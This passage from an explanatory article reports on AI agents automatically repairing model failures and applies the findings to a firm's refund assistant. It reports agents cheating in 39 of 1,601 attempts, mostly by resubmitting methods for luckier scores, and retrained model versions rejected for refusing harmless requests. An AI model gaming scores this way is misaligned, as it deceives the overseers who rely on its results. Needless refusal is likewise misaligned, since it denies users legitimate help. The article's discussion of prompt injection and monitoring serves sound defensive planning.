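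The score combined three to five tests so that a method earned nothing unless it improved all of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on another test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

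Anthropic cautions against reading this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw any results and so could not improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. For deception, Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the people 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's ideas. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which would put that idea between 62% and 71%.

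Some of this could transfer to the refund firm because it can retrain its own model, which a firm using a hosted model usually cannot do. Anthropic has released the software, and running an agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960 plus processor rental. The agents may not need much data either, since the winning method in a separate trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 used about 2,400 training examples. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another free tool that fine-tunes away reported failures with little human work.

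The tests are much harder to transfer. The agents had public tests as targets, and the researchers read about 25 examples from each test and 25 of the model's replies before using it. No public test covers this shop's refunds, so the firm would have to build its own. It would need several different tests, because training against a single one produced the repair that failed elsewhere. Chen and colleagues see the work as a partnership in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

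As a side effect, instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them, including prompt injection. A shop's assistant may therefore follow the returns policy less well. The check on capabilities missed the decline because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In a larger experiment on a model with 32 billion parameters, the researchers rejected 73 versions, 69 of them for refusing too many harmless requests. The highest score was 48 among the rejected versions and 22 among the acceptable ones.

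Someone also has to supervise the agents. A monitor detected cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. An engineer who reruns a failed test until the repair passes is doing the same thing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run safety research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. That risk is lower for wrong refunds, which show up in a database, than for something like subtly bad advice.

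### Decisions for the developer

Even a good repair leaves some risk. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. A firm therefore has to decide how much loss it can accept, and a limit on payments makes that decision easier. If the refund tool pays out at most $500 a day without approval, attacks on the assistant can't cost the firm more than $500 a day in automatic refunds. But honest customers have to wait for approval once the day's limit is reached.

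The firm cannot limit the harm from a leaked address, because it cannot take the information back. It might reasonably accept a few wrong $20 refunds a month but still refuse to launch while any known attack reveals a customer's address.

The firm should write down its conditions for release before the test results arrive. Otherwise, whoever promised the retail chain a launch date will be tempted to dismiss the remaining failures as minor. If the refund tool's checks fail their tests, the firm could still launch an assistant that answers questions and proposes refunds, then switch on automatic payment once the checks pass.

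How much to retest depends on what has changed. After editing the system prompt, the firm can rerun its stored attacks and the honest requests. After switching models or fine-tuning again, it also needs to repeat the comparison of refusals. If the assistant gains a new tool or starts reading a new kind of input, such as customers' photographs of damaged goods, the stored attacks won't cover it, and someone has to work out what a fraudster could do with it before writing new ones.
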